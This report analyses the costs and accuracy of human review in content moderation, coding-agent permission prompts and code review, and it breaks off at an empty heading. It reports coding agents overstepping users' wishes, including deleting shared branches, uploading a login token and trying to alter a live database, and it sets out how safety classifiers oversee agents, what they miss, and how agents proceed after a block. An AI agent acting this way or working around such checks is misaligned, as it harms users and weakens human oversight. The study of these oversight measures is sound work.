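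Users in the EU have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms under the DSA and won 30% of the time, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, independent bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. People mostly appeal when they think the platform got it wrong, so these aren't error rates for moderation as a whole.

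### What a review costs per item

The clearest cost comparison comes from *brand safety*, the business of keeping advertisements away from content that advertisers dislike. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared how professional reviewers and six AI models judged 1,500 videos from the main platforms. Each video was a test case for one of three categories, which were drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Reviewers and models both worked from at most the first 60 seconds of each video. The models answered yes-or-no questions such as "does the video feature alcohol?" without special training for the task.

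In the table, precision is the share of flagged videos that belonged to the category, and recall is the share of videos in the category that the reviewer or model flagged. Costs per video are the study's totals divided by 1,500.

| Reviewer | Cost per video | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 65 cents | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 28 cents | 94% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 cents | 92% | 85% |
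| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 3.8 cents | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 1.8 cents | 87% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 31 cents | 87% | 86% |

On these figures, the human reviewers made about 40 mistakes in 1,500 videos and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite made about 160. Human review cost $946 more, or roughly $8 for each mistake avoided. That expense is much easier to justify for keeping footage of a killing away from a child than for keeping one ad away from a video about beer.

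The comparison probably makes the human reviewers look better than it should, because a senior colleague scored them by checking only a sample of their work, and their labels were also the standard for scoring the models. Levi and colleagues work for Zefr, a brand-safety company, and the models they tested are now well behind the best available.

The sample was also unusual because more than half of the videos were risky. If only one in a hundred were, and error rates on safe videos stayed the same, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite would wrongly flag about 18 safe videos for every risky one it caught, and the human reviewers would wrongly flag two or three. A platform that removes posts automatically therefore has to set a high cut-off score and accept that it will miss more violations.

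Ordinary moderators may work faster than Zefr's reviewers did. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites a 2020 estimate that each moderator at the large platforms handled 600 to 800 items a day. Over an eight-hour shift, that is 36 to 48 seconds per item, or 15 to 20 cents at an assumed wage of $15 an hour.

Newer AI seems to moderate content more accurately than people on average, at least in tests run by a company that wants to use it. In March, Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that its newer systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. By November it had a broader and more modest result. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and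 find 10% more violations. The second result is probably the better guide, since a company announcing a new system is likely to pick its best examples.

### Error rates in the platforms' own reports

The DSA requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rates of their automated moderation (European Commission). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in a common format, which cover eight platforms in the second half of 2025.

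| Platform | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube (user content) | 86% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (ads) | 96% | 99.96% |

The platforms also report overall accuracy, which is close to useless here because nearly all posts are harmless. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, even though its software misses about half of all violations. If one post in 10,000 breaks the rules, software that misses half of the violations still gets 99.995% of posts right.

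Precision is more informative because it gives the rate of false vetoes. Facebook reported taking about 172 million actions in the EU on its own initiative to enforce its terms. If 4% were mistaken, Facebook would have made about 7 million mistakes in six months. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) instead measures mistakes against all content, stating that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. But people produced hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of each 100 billion is 100 million.

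These figures have had little outside checking, and some are hard to believe. YouTube's software surely catches more than 0.15% of violations, so YouTube presumably calculated recall in an unusual way. TikTok reported 259 million actions on its own initiative in its summary report but only 169 million in the EU's public database of individual decisions. X marked nearly all of its decisions in the database as made without automation, although it supposedly made them on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues advise caution in comparing platforms, which seems right.

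The automated share of decisions is just as uncertain. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions in the database as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, but described extensive automation in their summary reports. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators without explaining what they do. Social Media Today gives TikTok's latest figure for moderators in the EU as 3,738.

### Why hours matter

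Most posts get their audience early. Schneider and Rizoiu measure this with a post's *half-life*, the time it takes to draw half of the direct reactions it will ever get. They cite 2023 figures of 24 minutes for Twitter (now X), 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. A moderator who takes three hours would therefore act after a typical Twitter post has drawn most of its reactions, but well before a typical YouTube video has.

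Their model treats harmful posts somewhat like an infection. Each one sets off an average of *n* further harmful posts, each of those sets off *n* more, and so on. If *n* is below one, the total, including the first post, is 1/(1 − *n*). With *n* at 0.75, one post leads to four. If the platform removes every harmful post after a time *t*, each has time to set off only *m* others, where

*m* = *n* × (1 − (*c*/(*c* + *t*))^*θ*)

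Here *c* is 30 seconds, and *θ* measures how quickly interest fades. The share of harmful posts avoided is then

*h* = (*n* − *m*)/(1 − *m*)

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from late 2022 with the hashtag #climatescam or #americafirst. The typical *n* was 0.75 for #climatescam and 0.44 for #americafirst, with half-lives of about 7 and 14 minutes. They found that removal after 24 hours would prevent 29% of harmful posts on #climatescam and 13% on #americafirst. The other rows in the table come from putting their typical values into the same formulas.

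| Removal after posting | #climatescam | #americafirst |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 75% | 44% |
| 10 minutes | 58% | 30% |
| 1 hour | 47% | 23% |
| 3 hours | 41% | 19% |
| 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
| 1 week | 20% | 9% |

Even instant removal can't bring the total to zero, because the total includes the first post. Delay matters most in the first few minutes. On #climatescam, a ten-minute delay reduces the benefit of removal by 17 percentage points, and extending the delay to 24 hours reduces it by another 29. A platform that adds a three-hour human check to a removal its software could make immediately loses close to half of the benefit on this topic, and more than half on #americafirst.

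Removal after 24 hours still helps, even though half of the reactions come within minutes, because the model assumes that interest drops quickly at first and then fades slowly. About 14% of the direct reactions to a typical #climatescam post are therefore still to come a day later. If interest instead halved every seven and a half minutes, almost none would remain by then. The model also assumes that harmful posts spread like any others on the topic, and that the platform finds and removes every follow-on post with the same delay. It counts posts, not views or actual injury.

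Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, simulated about 10,000 accounts that follow one another and share posts. The simulation deleted illegal posts at random, so that the average delay matched a chosen length. Average delays below nine hours cut the amount of illegal content in circulation and the number of people who saw it by 95% or more. With an average delay of a day, exposure fell by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days removal made no noticeable difference to the amount in circulation.

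That 60% is far above Schneider and Rizoiu's 13% to 29%, partly because the simulation doesn't remove every post at the same age. If the average removal time is a day, half of the illegal posts are gone within 17 hours and some within minutes. Truong and colleagues also assume, for lack of data, that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones. In both models, each hour of delay matters a great deal at first and less later, but there is little reason to trust the exact percentages.

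**How much of the delay is human**

Actual delays are much longer than a moderator's queue could explain. From 2024 entries in the EU database, Truong and colleagues estimated that illegal content stayed up for an average of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. Copyright cases made up 92% of YouTube's total. YouTube's average for hate speech was 12 days, close to TikTok's 10. Illegal-content cases are unusual, since platforms base more than 99% of their decisions on their own rules rather than the law.

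Most of that time seems to pass before anyone notices the post. In the platforms' 2024 reports, the median response time after a notification was mostly below 24 hours. In the second half of 2025, TikTok took a median of 3.05 hours to respond to reports of illegal hate speech and reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within a day, according to Social Media Today.

If violating posts go unnoticed for weeks, a platform would gain little from cutting three hours of review. But as software gets better at spotting violations within seconds, those three hours become most of the remaining delay, as Amdahl's law predicts. A platform can avoid this problem by hiding a doubtful post, or showing it to fewer people, until a moderator has reviewed it. Truong and colleagues suggest showing posts to fewer people in cases that need careful assessment.

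### YouTube without its reviewers in 2020

Until early 2020, when YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic, people usually checked the videos its software flagged as suspicious. These checks prevented many mistakes. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter.

With far fewer reviewers, YouTube could either flag only as many videos as the reviewers could check, which would leave more harmful videos online, or let the software remove videos without human review. It chose the software and knowingly accepted more wrong removals, especially for violent extremism and child safety. Total removals in those two areas more than tripled.

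YouTube said it removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, more than double the previous quarter. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and restored videos rose from about 41,000 to 161,000, according to The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. YouTube was therefore wrong in about a quarter of appealed cases before the change and about half afterwards.

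The restored videos amount to 1.4% of removals, but the error rate was probably higher. Fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal, and some people whose harmless videos were removed presumably didn't appeal. YouTube also reduced the harm from wrong removals by putting extra staff on appeals and usually not issuing strikes, its formal penalties against an account, when no person had reviewed the video.

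The benefit of automated removal on YouTube was speed. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020) reports that about 44% of the removed videos had no views and over 70% had fewer than ten. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, presented this as proof of AI's power. The figures are good evidence that the software removed videos quickly, but they don't show that the removals were correct, because a harmless video removed within minutes would also have no views.

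By September, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Mohan said the company relied on trained people for more nuanced decisions, "especially in areas like hate speech, or medical misinformation or harassment", as quoted in Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause*.

The episode shows that, with the software of 2020, human reviewers let YouTube flag videos widely without removing everything it flagged. But YouTube deliberately set the software to remove too much, so the doubled success rate on appeal reflects that choice as well as the software's ability. The videos people uploaded during the pandemic may also have been harder to judge.

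### From human moderators to AI in 2025 and 2026

Platforms are now choosing to take people out of content review. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would reduce its use of outside moderation companies over the next few years, as its AI proved better than its current methods. Those companies include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The 90% seems to refer to review work rather than staff. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) describes a target of more than 90% of the review workload, for certain formats, by the end of the year. Meta intends to keep people for the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled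 accounts and reports to the police.

The number of TikTok moderators for the EU fell 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026. The latest figure is 64 higher than in the second half of 2025. Automation may not explain the whole decline. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain have affected hundreds of workers as the platforms turn to AI and also move some of the work elsewhere. Some of the moderators TikTok fired are fighting the cuts, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026).

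**What has happened to quality**

TikTok's published error rates don't show whether its moderation got worse. TikTok (2025) claimed 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. For the second half, it reported that 97.6% of automated decisions were correct, according to Social Media Today. The second error rate is three times the first, but the EU's common reporting format was introduced between the two reports, and TikTok probably changed what it was measuring.

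Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the company's move toward AI moderation had been "a mess", with AI systems that misread nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts they shouldn't. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's description of "skeleton teams" that had lost as much as half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta responded that its AI systems had made fewer mistakes than humans in its tests.

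Both accounts could be true. Results could improve by 13% on average but get worse in smaller languages, and Levi and colleagues also found that models did worse on videos that weren't in English. The employees also complained that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. A test that compares first decisions wouldn't measure this, though it matters a good deal to someone whose account was removed by mistake.

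Automation also changes how mistakes occur, because a software fault can affect every post at once, while a tired moderator makes mistakes one post at a time. In late 2025, for example, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals.

**The price of putting people back**

TikTok's EU figures allow a rough estimate of how many more people it would need to confirm every automated removal. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them (about 98 million) without human review. If a moderator can check 600 to 800 a day and works 125 days in the half-year, TikTok would need about 1,000 to 1,300 more people, at most half as many as it has shed since 2024.

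If 97.6% of automated removals are correct, a moderator would have to check about 42 removed videos, on average, to find one wrong removal. That would cost $6 to $8 at 15 to 20 cents a check, or $27 at the 65 cents Levi and colleagues measured. The cost would be higher in practice because moderators would miss some of the wrong removals. If the videos stayed up while awaiting review, viewers would also be exposed to the ones that should be removed.

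The total would be about $30 million to $40 million a year at the lower rate and $130 million at the higher one. A hypothetical platform with $10 billion a year in European revenue would spend between 0.3% and 1.3% of it. The platform could afford that, but it would be at a noticeable cost disadvantage if its rivals didn't pay.

The 94.1% is a share of removals, which are only part of moderators' work. People took part in only about 6 million removals, or 13 per moderator per working day. Since a moderator can check hundreds of items in a day, moderators must spend most of their time on posts that stay up, appeals and other tasks.

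### Whether careful review pays for the platform

Moderation errors mainly hurt the person whose post is wrongly removed or the people who see a violation that was missed. The platform loses money only if users leave, advertisers object or a regulator fines it. A lender loses money directly when its officer misses a bad loan, so a platform has a weaker reason than a lender to pay for review, even where the total harm is just as large.

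Advertisers pay firms such as Zefr to keep their ads away from violence or drugs, and the law may forbid some of them, such as alcohol brands, from advertising to children. But brand-safety software moves the ad without removing the post. Advertisers who can buy this protection separately have less reason to demand better moderation from the platform, and the platform has less to gain from hiring moderators.

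Advertising can also give platforms a reason to review less. A platform earns money from a fraudulent ad until it takes the ad down, so better review reduces its income at first. Meta still removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, and one of its newer AI systems cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. Presumably Meta expects to earn the money back through users' and advertisers' trust, or at least to avoid trouble with regulators.

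YouTube's decisions in 2020 suggest that it feared losing its video creators. It gave up some of its power to punish rule-breakers and paid for more staff on appeals, which would make little sense if wrong removals cost it nothing. None of these examples shows how much revenue a platform keeps for each mistake a moderator prevents. On the TikTok estimate, confirming every removal would pay for itself only if each wrongly removed video cost the platform at least $6 to $27 in lost business. That seems plausible for a popular creator who might leave for a rival, but not for a typical user with a few dozen followers.

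## Approving a coding agent's actions one by one

Moderators mostly check posts that are already online. Companies that make coding agents began with a stricter check, in which the agent stops before a potentially damaging step and waits for the user's approval. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped making this the default in most plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users were approving almost everything. Its data on these approvals are unusually detailed, but they come from the company that sells the product.

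### Permission prompts and the ways around them

A coding agent is a language model that can use a programmer's tools. If a developer asks it to fix a bug, it searches the code, edits files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. A *permission prompt* interrupts this work to show the developer a command or file change, and the agent waits until the developer approves or rejects it.

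Approval prompts guard against damage that may not show in the finished code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes internal incidents in which agents deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. The agents were trying to finish their tasks but went further than the users wanted.

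Users who are tired of prompts have four alternatives. An *allow-rule* approves a type of command in advance. A narrow rule, such as one for running a code formatter, is fairly safe, but many users write much broader ones. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent do almost anything, because a Python script can delete files or send data over the internet. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands.

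A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. The code editor Zed has one that, by default, stops the agent from writing outside the project's folders, changing the project's version history or using the network. The agent needs approval only for actions that reach outside the sandbox. The drawback is that somebody has to configure each new capability.

Users can also turn prompts off altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start that way.

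The fourth alternative is a *classifier*, a second AI model that checks risky actions in place of the user. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without a check, since users can undo those edits. The classifier checks most other actions. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action it has flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

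Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 real actions in a separate set in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

### What users approve and reject

Few users seem to read permission prompts carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them, up from 93% in its earlier account. When the agent presents a plan for the whole task before starting, users reject 39% of the plans.

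Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them, so the 97% approval rate for commands doesn't prove that developers are careless. The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show how many dangers they catch, because a developer may reject a safe plan just to have the work done differently. But developers reject plans 13 times as often as commands, so they are presumably reading the plans. They refuse only 3% of commands, so mistaken refusals affect at most three command prompts in 100.

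Independent surveys are consistent with this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle approval prompts. About half said they read them carefully, a fifth approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants had used an "Always Allow" button just to stop the prompts.

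In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's finished code, the figure was 61%. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since 70% of developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many prompts they click through.

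A prompt can also be hard to judge. Of the 290 incident reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved automatically approved actions and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, for example, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Incident reports can't show how often prompts work, just as they can't for Citigroup's pop-up warnings.

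### A dangerous command among the routine ones

To test whether people would approve dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

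Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The table also shows what human review would add to the classifier. The classifier alone stopped 937 commands, and adding the testers would have raised the total to 943. The six extra commands are about 5% of those the classifier missed. Six cases are too few for a precise rate, but the human contribution would still be small if the true number were several times higher.

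Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Some of the decline may have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were those who clicked through fastest, but fatigue is a likely cause too. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people don't easily switch in the middle of a task from quick, automatic judgements to slow, deliberate ones, which is what catching a single bad command among dozens of good ones requires.

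People did better in an independent experiment. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse requests from an agent doing office work. With a plain prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests. But half of all the requests were unsafe, and judging them was the volunteers' only task. Dangerous commands are much rarer in real coding, so Anthropic's design is more realistic in that respect. It is less realistic in that its testers weren't working on their own projects. A developer whose own database was at risk might check more carefully.

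The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that a classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

**Harm in real sessions**

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used an AI model to grade the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and to judge whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. A grade of 7 means something like deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode involved harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

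These are shares of flagged sessions only. Suppose the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 automatic ones. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 automatic ones, so automatic mode would look slightly worse.

Users also chose their mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving automatic mode to check each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual approval works well. The tester study is much better evidence because the person and the classifier judged the same commands.

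### What a prompt costs

Data on how long developers take to answer approval prompts in ordinary work don't seem to be public, but two experiments with everyday tasks give a range. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve each of an agent's 18 actions took 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16 seconds with a plain prompt and 33 seconds with one that explained the consequences.

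The table assumes a session with 50 prompts and values a developer's time at $75 an hour, the figure the CFTC used for trading firms. In the last row, the developer is busy with something else and takes five minutes to notice each prompt.

| How the developer answers | Developer's time | Cost of that time | Time the agent stands idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks quickly (8 seconds) | 7 minutes | $8 | 7 minutes |
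| Reads a plain prompt (16 seconds) | 13 minutes | $17 | 13 minutes |
| Reads a full explanation (33 seconds) | 28 minutes | $34 | 28 minutes |
| Works elsewhere, then clicks quickly | 7 minutes | $8 | over 4 hours |

The last row leaves out the effort of switching between tasks, but the agent's lost time can still matter far more than the developer's. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m., let it run until 5 a.m. and found three finished pieces of work in the morning. If the agent had needed permission for its actions, it would have stopped at the first prompt after the engineer went to bed. Across all Claude Code use, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

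OpenAI has similar figures for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a sample of 10,000 actions inside the company. A sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user. A reviewing model approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found another way to proceed in four of the refused cases, so only three actions reached a person, which cut interruptions by a factor of more than 200. These figures measure how much waiting the reviewing model removes, but not how many of the 713 approvals were right.

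**The price of each catch**

Answering a prompt in 8 seconds costs about 17 cents of a developer's time. If one prompt in 1,000 shows a dangerous command, a firm pays $167 for every 1,000 answers. At the testers' average detection rate, that is about $1,200 for each dangerous command stopped. At the 5% detection rate seen after 50 prompts, it is about $3,300.

Either price could be worth paying if human review were the only thing protecting a live database from the agent. But if a classifier already checks the same commands, each additional catch costs about $29,000, because the testers stopped only six of 1,053 commands that the classifier would have allowed. If one command in 100 were dangerous, all three prices would fall by 90%.

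### The 25% gap in output

Anthropic reports that among business customers that have adopted automatic mode, people who use the mode submit about 25% more *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a project's code. This is the only published figure here that comes close to measuring how much prompts reduce output, but it isn't an estimate of automatic mode's effect.

Users chose the mode themselves. Developers who hand most of their work to agents gain more from turning off prompts than occasional users do, and would probably submit more pull requests in either mode. Anthropic describes no adjustment for such differences, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Pull requests also range from corrected typos to new features.

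The time saved on clicking is too small to explain the 25% gap. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day at 8 seconds each spends 13 minutes on them, or less than 3% of an eight-hour day, so removing them would raise output by about 3%. To explain the whole gap, prompts would have to take up a fifth of the day, which means 720 prompts at 8 seconds each. Most of the gap must therefore come from agents that no longer wait for an absent developer, from developers running several agents at once, or from differences between the users. Only the first two are benefits of removing prompts, so the true effect is probably smaller than 25%.

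### Fewer and larger decisions

Frequent small approvals take time and catch few problems. People supervise coding agents better when each decision is larger and they can see what it means. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the plain prompt showed only a short description of the next action. The fullest version also quoted the user's original instructions and explained the combined effect of the action and the steps before it. People approved 55% of unsafe requests with the plain prompt and 24% with the fullest one. However, the fullest prompt took twice as long, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 8% to 14%. These figures are rough because each version was tested on only 20 people. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products still show a bare command on a single line.

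Asking less often isn't enough by itself. One group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group approved 67% of the prompts for actions that went beyond the assigned task, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. The participants who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Some of the extra actions were mild, such as calling an airport to confirm a flight, so approving them wasn't always a mistake.

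The best interval between checks depends on how often the agent goes wrong. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, model the choice as a balance between time spent checking and time spent finding and redoing bad steps. In a simplified version, the cost per step is

*c*/*k* + *e* × *r* × *k*/2

where *k* is the number of steps between checks, *c* is the time a check takes, *e* is the chance that a step goes wrong, and *r* is the time needed to inspect and redo one step. The cost is lowest when *k* = √(2*c*/(*er*)). If a check takes 30 seconds, 2% of steps go wrong, and inspecting and redoing a step takes 30 seconds, the user should check every ten steps, at a cost of 6 seconds per step. A quick click at every step costs at least 8. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the best interval doubles to 20 steps.

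In a test with 48 people and a simulated agent, a few well-placed checks cut the time to finish a task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of the participants preferred them. The model applies only when users can undo mistakes, which excludes a command that wipes a live database.

Approving a plan in advance doesn't guard against such commands either. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, but agents don't always follow their plans. A developer might approve a plan to "clean up old branches" without expecting the agent to delete shared ones. Some firms therefore use a classifier to check routine commands and keep human approval for the most consequential actions. At Garner Health, for example, a manager set automatic mode not to approve messages to other people, according to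 Vorwerck. In the 400 seconds that a developer spends on 50 quick clicks, they could make 12 decisions of 33 seconds each, which is probably enough to review the plan and the few irreversible commands.

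## Human review of AI-written code before it is merged

A developer who lets a classifier approve an agent's commands still has to deal with the agent's finished code. In most software teams, a colleague reads each change before it becomes part of the product. This practice, called *code review*, lets the reviewer judge a whole change instead of one command at a time.

Whoever writes a change submits it in a pull request. A colleague reads the altered lines, comments on them, may ask for corrections and eventually approves the change. Someone then *merges* it into the project's main code, and the team later bundles many such changes into a release for users.

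When a team requires human review before merging, the review is a blocking approval. The change stays out of the product until a person approves it, even if an agent wrote the code unsupervised. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how GitHub's coding agent can take a task from a project's list and open a pull request on its own. A person still has to merge it. The agent can start another task in the meantime, so a slow reviewer delays the change but not the agent. Waiting is therefore less disruptive than it is with permission prompts, but unread pull requests can pile up.

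### Twice the code and the same reviewers

Suppose a team opens 80 pull requests a week, and each takes half an hour to review carefully. Reviewers have 50 hours a week for this and use 40. AI then doubles the team's output to 160 pull requests, which would take 80 hours to review carefully. If the reviewers' hours stay fixed, there are three possible results.

| Result | What reviewers do each week | Consequence |
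|---|---|---|
| Longer queue | Read 100 carefully and leave 60 waiting | 240 unread after four weeks |
| Thinner review | Read 88 carefully and skim 72 for five minutes each | 45% of changes barely checked |
| Fewer merges | Read 100 carefully while the team drops 60 | Reviewed output rises 25%, not 100% |

Since the queue would otherwise keep growing, the team eventually has to check less, merge less or find more reviewers, possibly AI systems.

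### A company that ordered twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer-support software company with several hundred engineers that faced this choice. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit their use of its AI tools. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

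Developers started using AI in different months, so one study compared the change in each developer's output around that month with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Individual developers' use of AI explains an increase of about 46%. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at the same time, so the data can't show how much of it was due to AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, which means developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

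More people were also writing code, so the company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The table applies the shares reported by He and colleagues to every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
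| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Of the 210 extra pull requests, human reviewers commented on about 26, approved another 96 silently (without comment), and did not review the other 88. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers surely read some of the silently approved pull requests carefully, but if they had doubled their careful reading, they would probably have found more to comment on. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%.

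Pull requests also took longer to merge for a while. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from the first saved change to merging. That figure fell in early 2026, but only because more changes were skipping careful review. Among pull requests that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the rush, 114 at the peak and 73 in 2026. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

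The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, so the number merged still nearly tripled. In terms of the worked example, the company got a temporary queue, a slightly lower merge rate and, above all, less thorough review.

**Did thinner review do any harm?**

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were not unusually likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. Perhaps the missing reviews had rarely stopped changes bad enough to undo, or AI reviewers caught those changes instead. The study can't show which explanation is right, because AI review spread across the whole company at once. Its measures would also miss damage that takes longer to appear, such as a security hole that nobody has found yet or code that nobody on the team understands.

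Software vendors report worse results. Hyrax (2026) summarises data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Median time in review rose by 441.5%, merges without any review by 31.3%, and incidents per pull request by 243%. Jellyfish, another vendor, found that its own developers who used an AI reviewer shipped about twice as many pull requests as those who didn't. But their median pull request took 17.8 hours to complete, compared with 5.5, which Jellyfish attributes to competition for human reviewers. Both companies sell tools for managing these problems, and neither set of figures comes from an experiment. The data support the finding that AI can lengthen the wait for review, but they are weak evidence of how much.

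**What full review would have cost**

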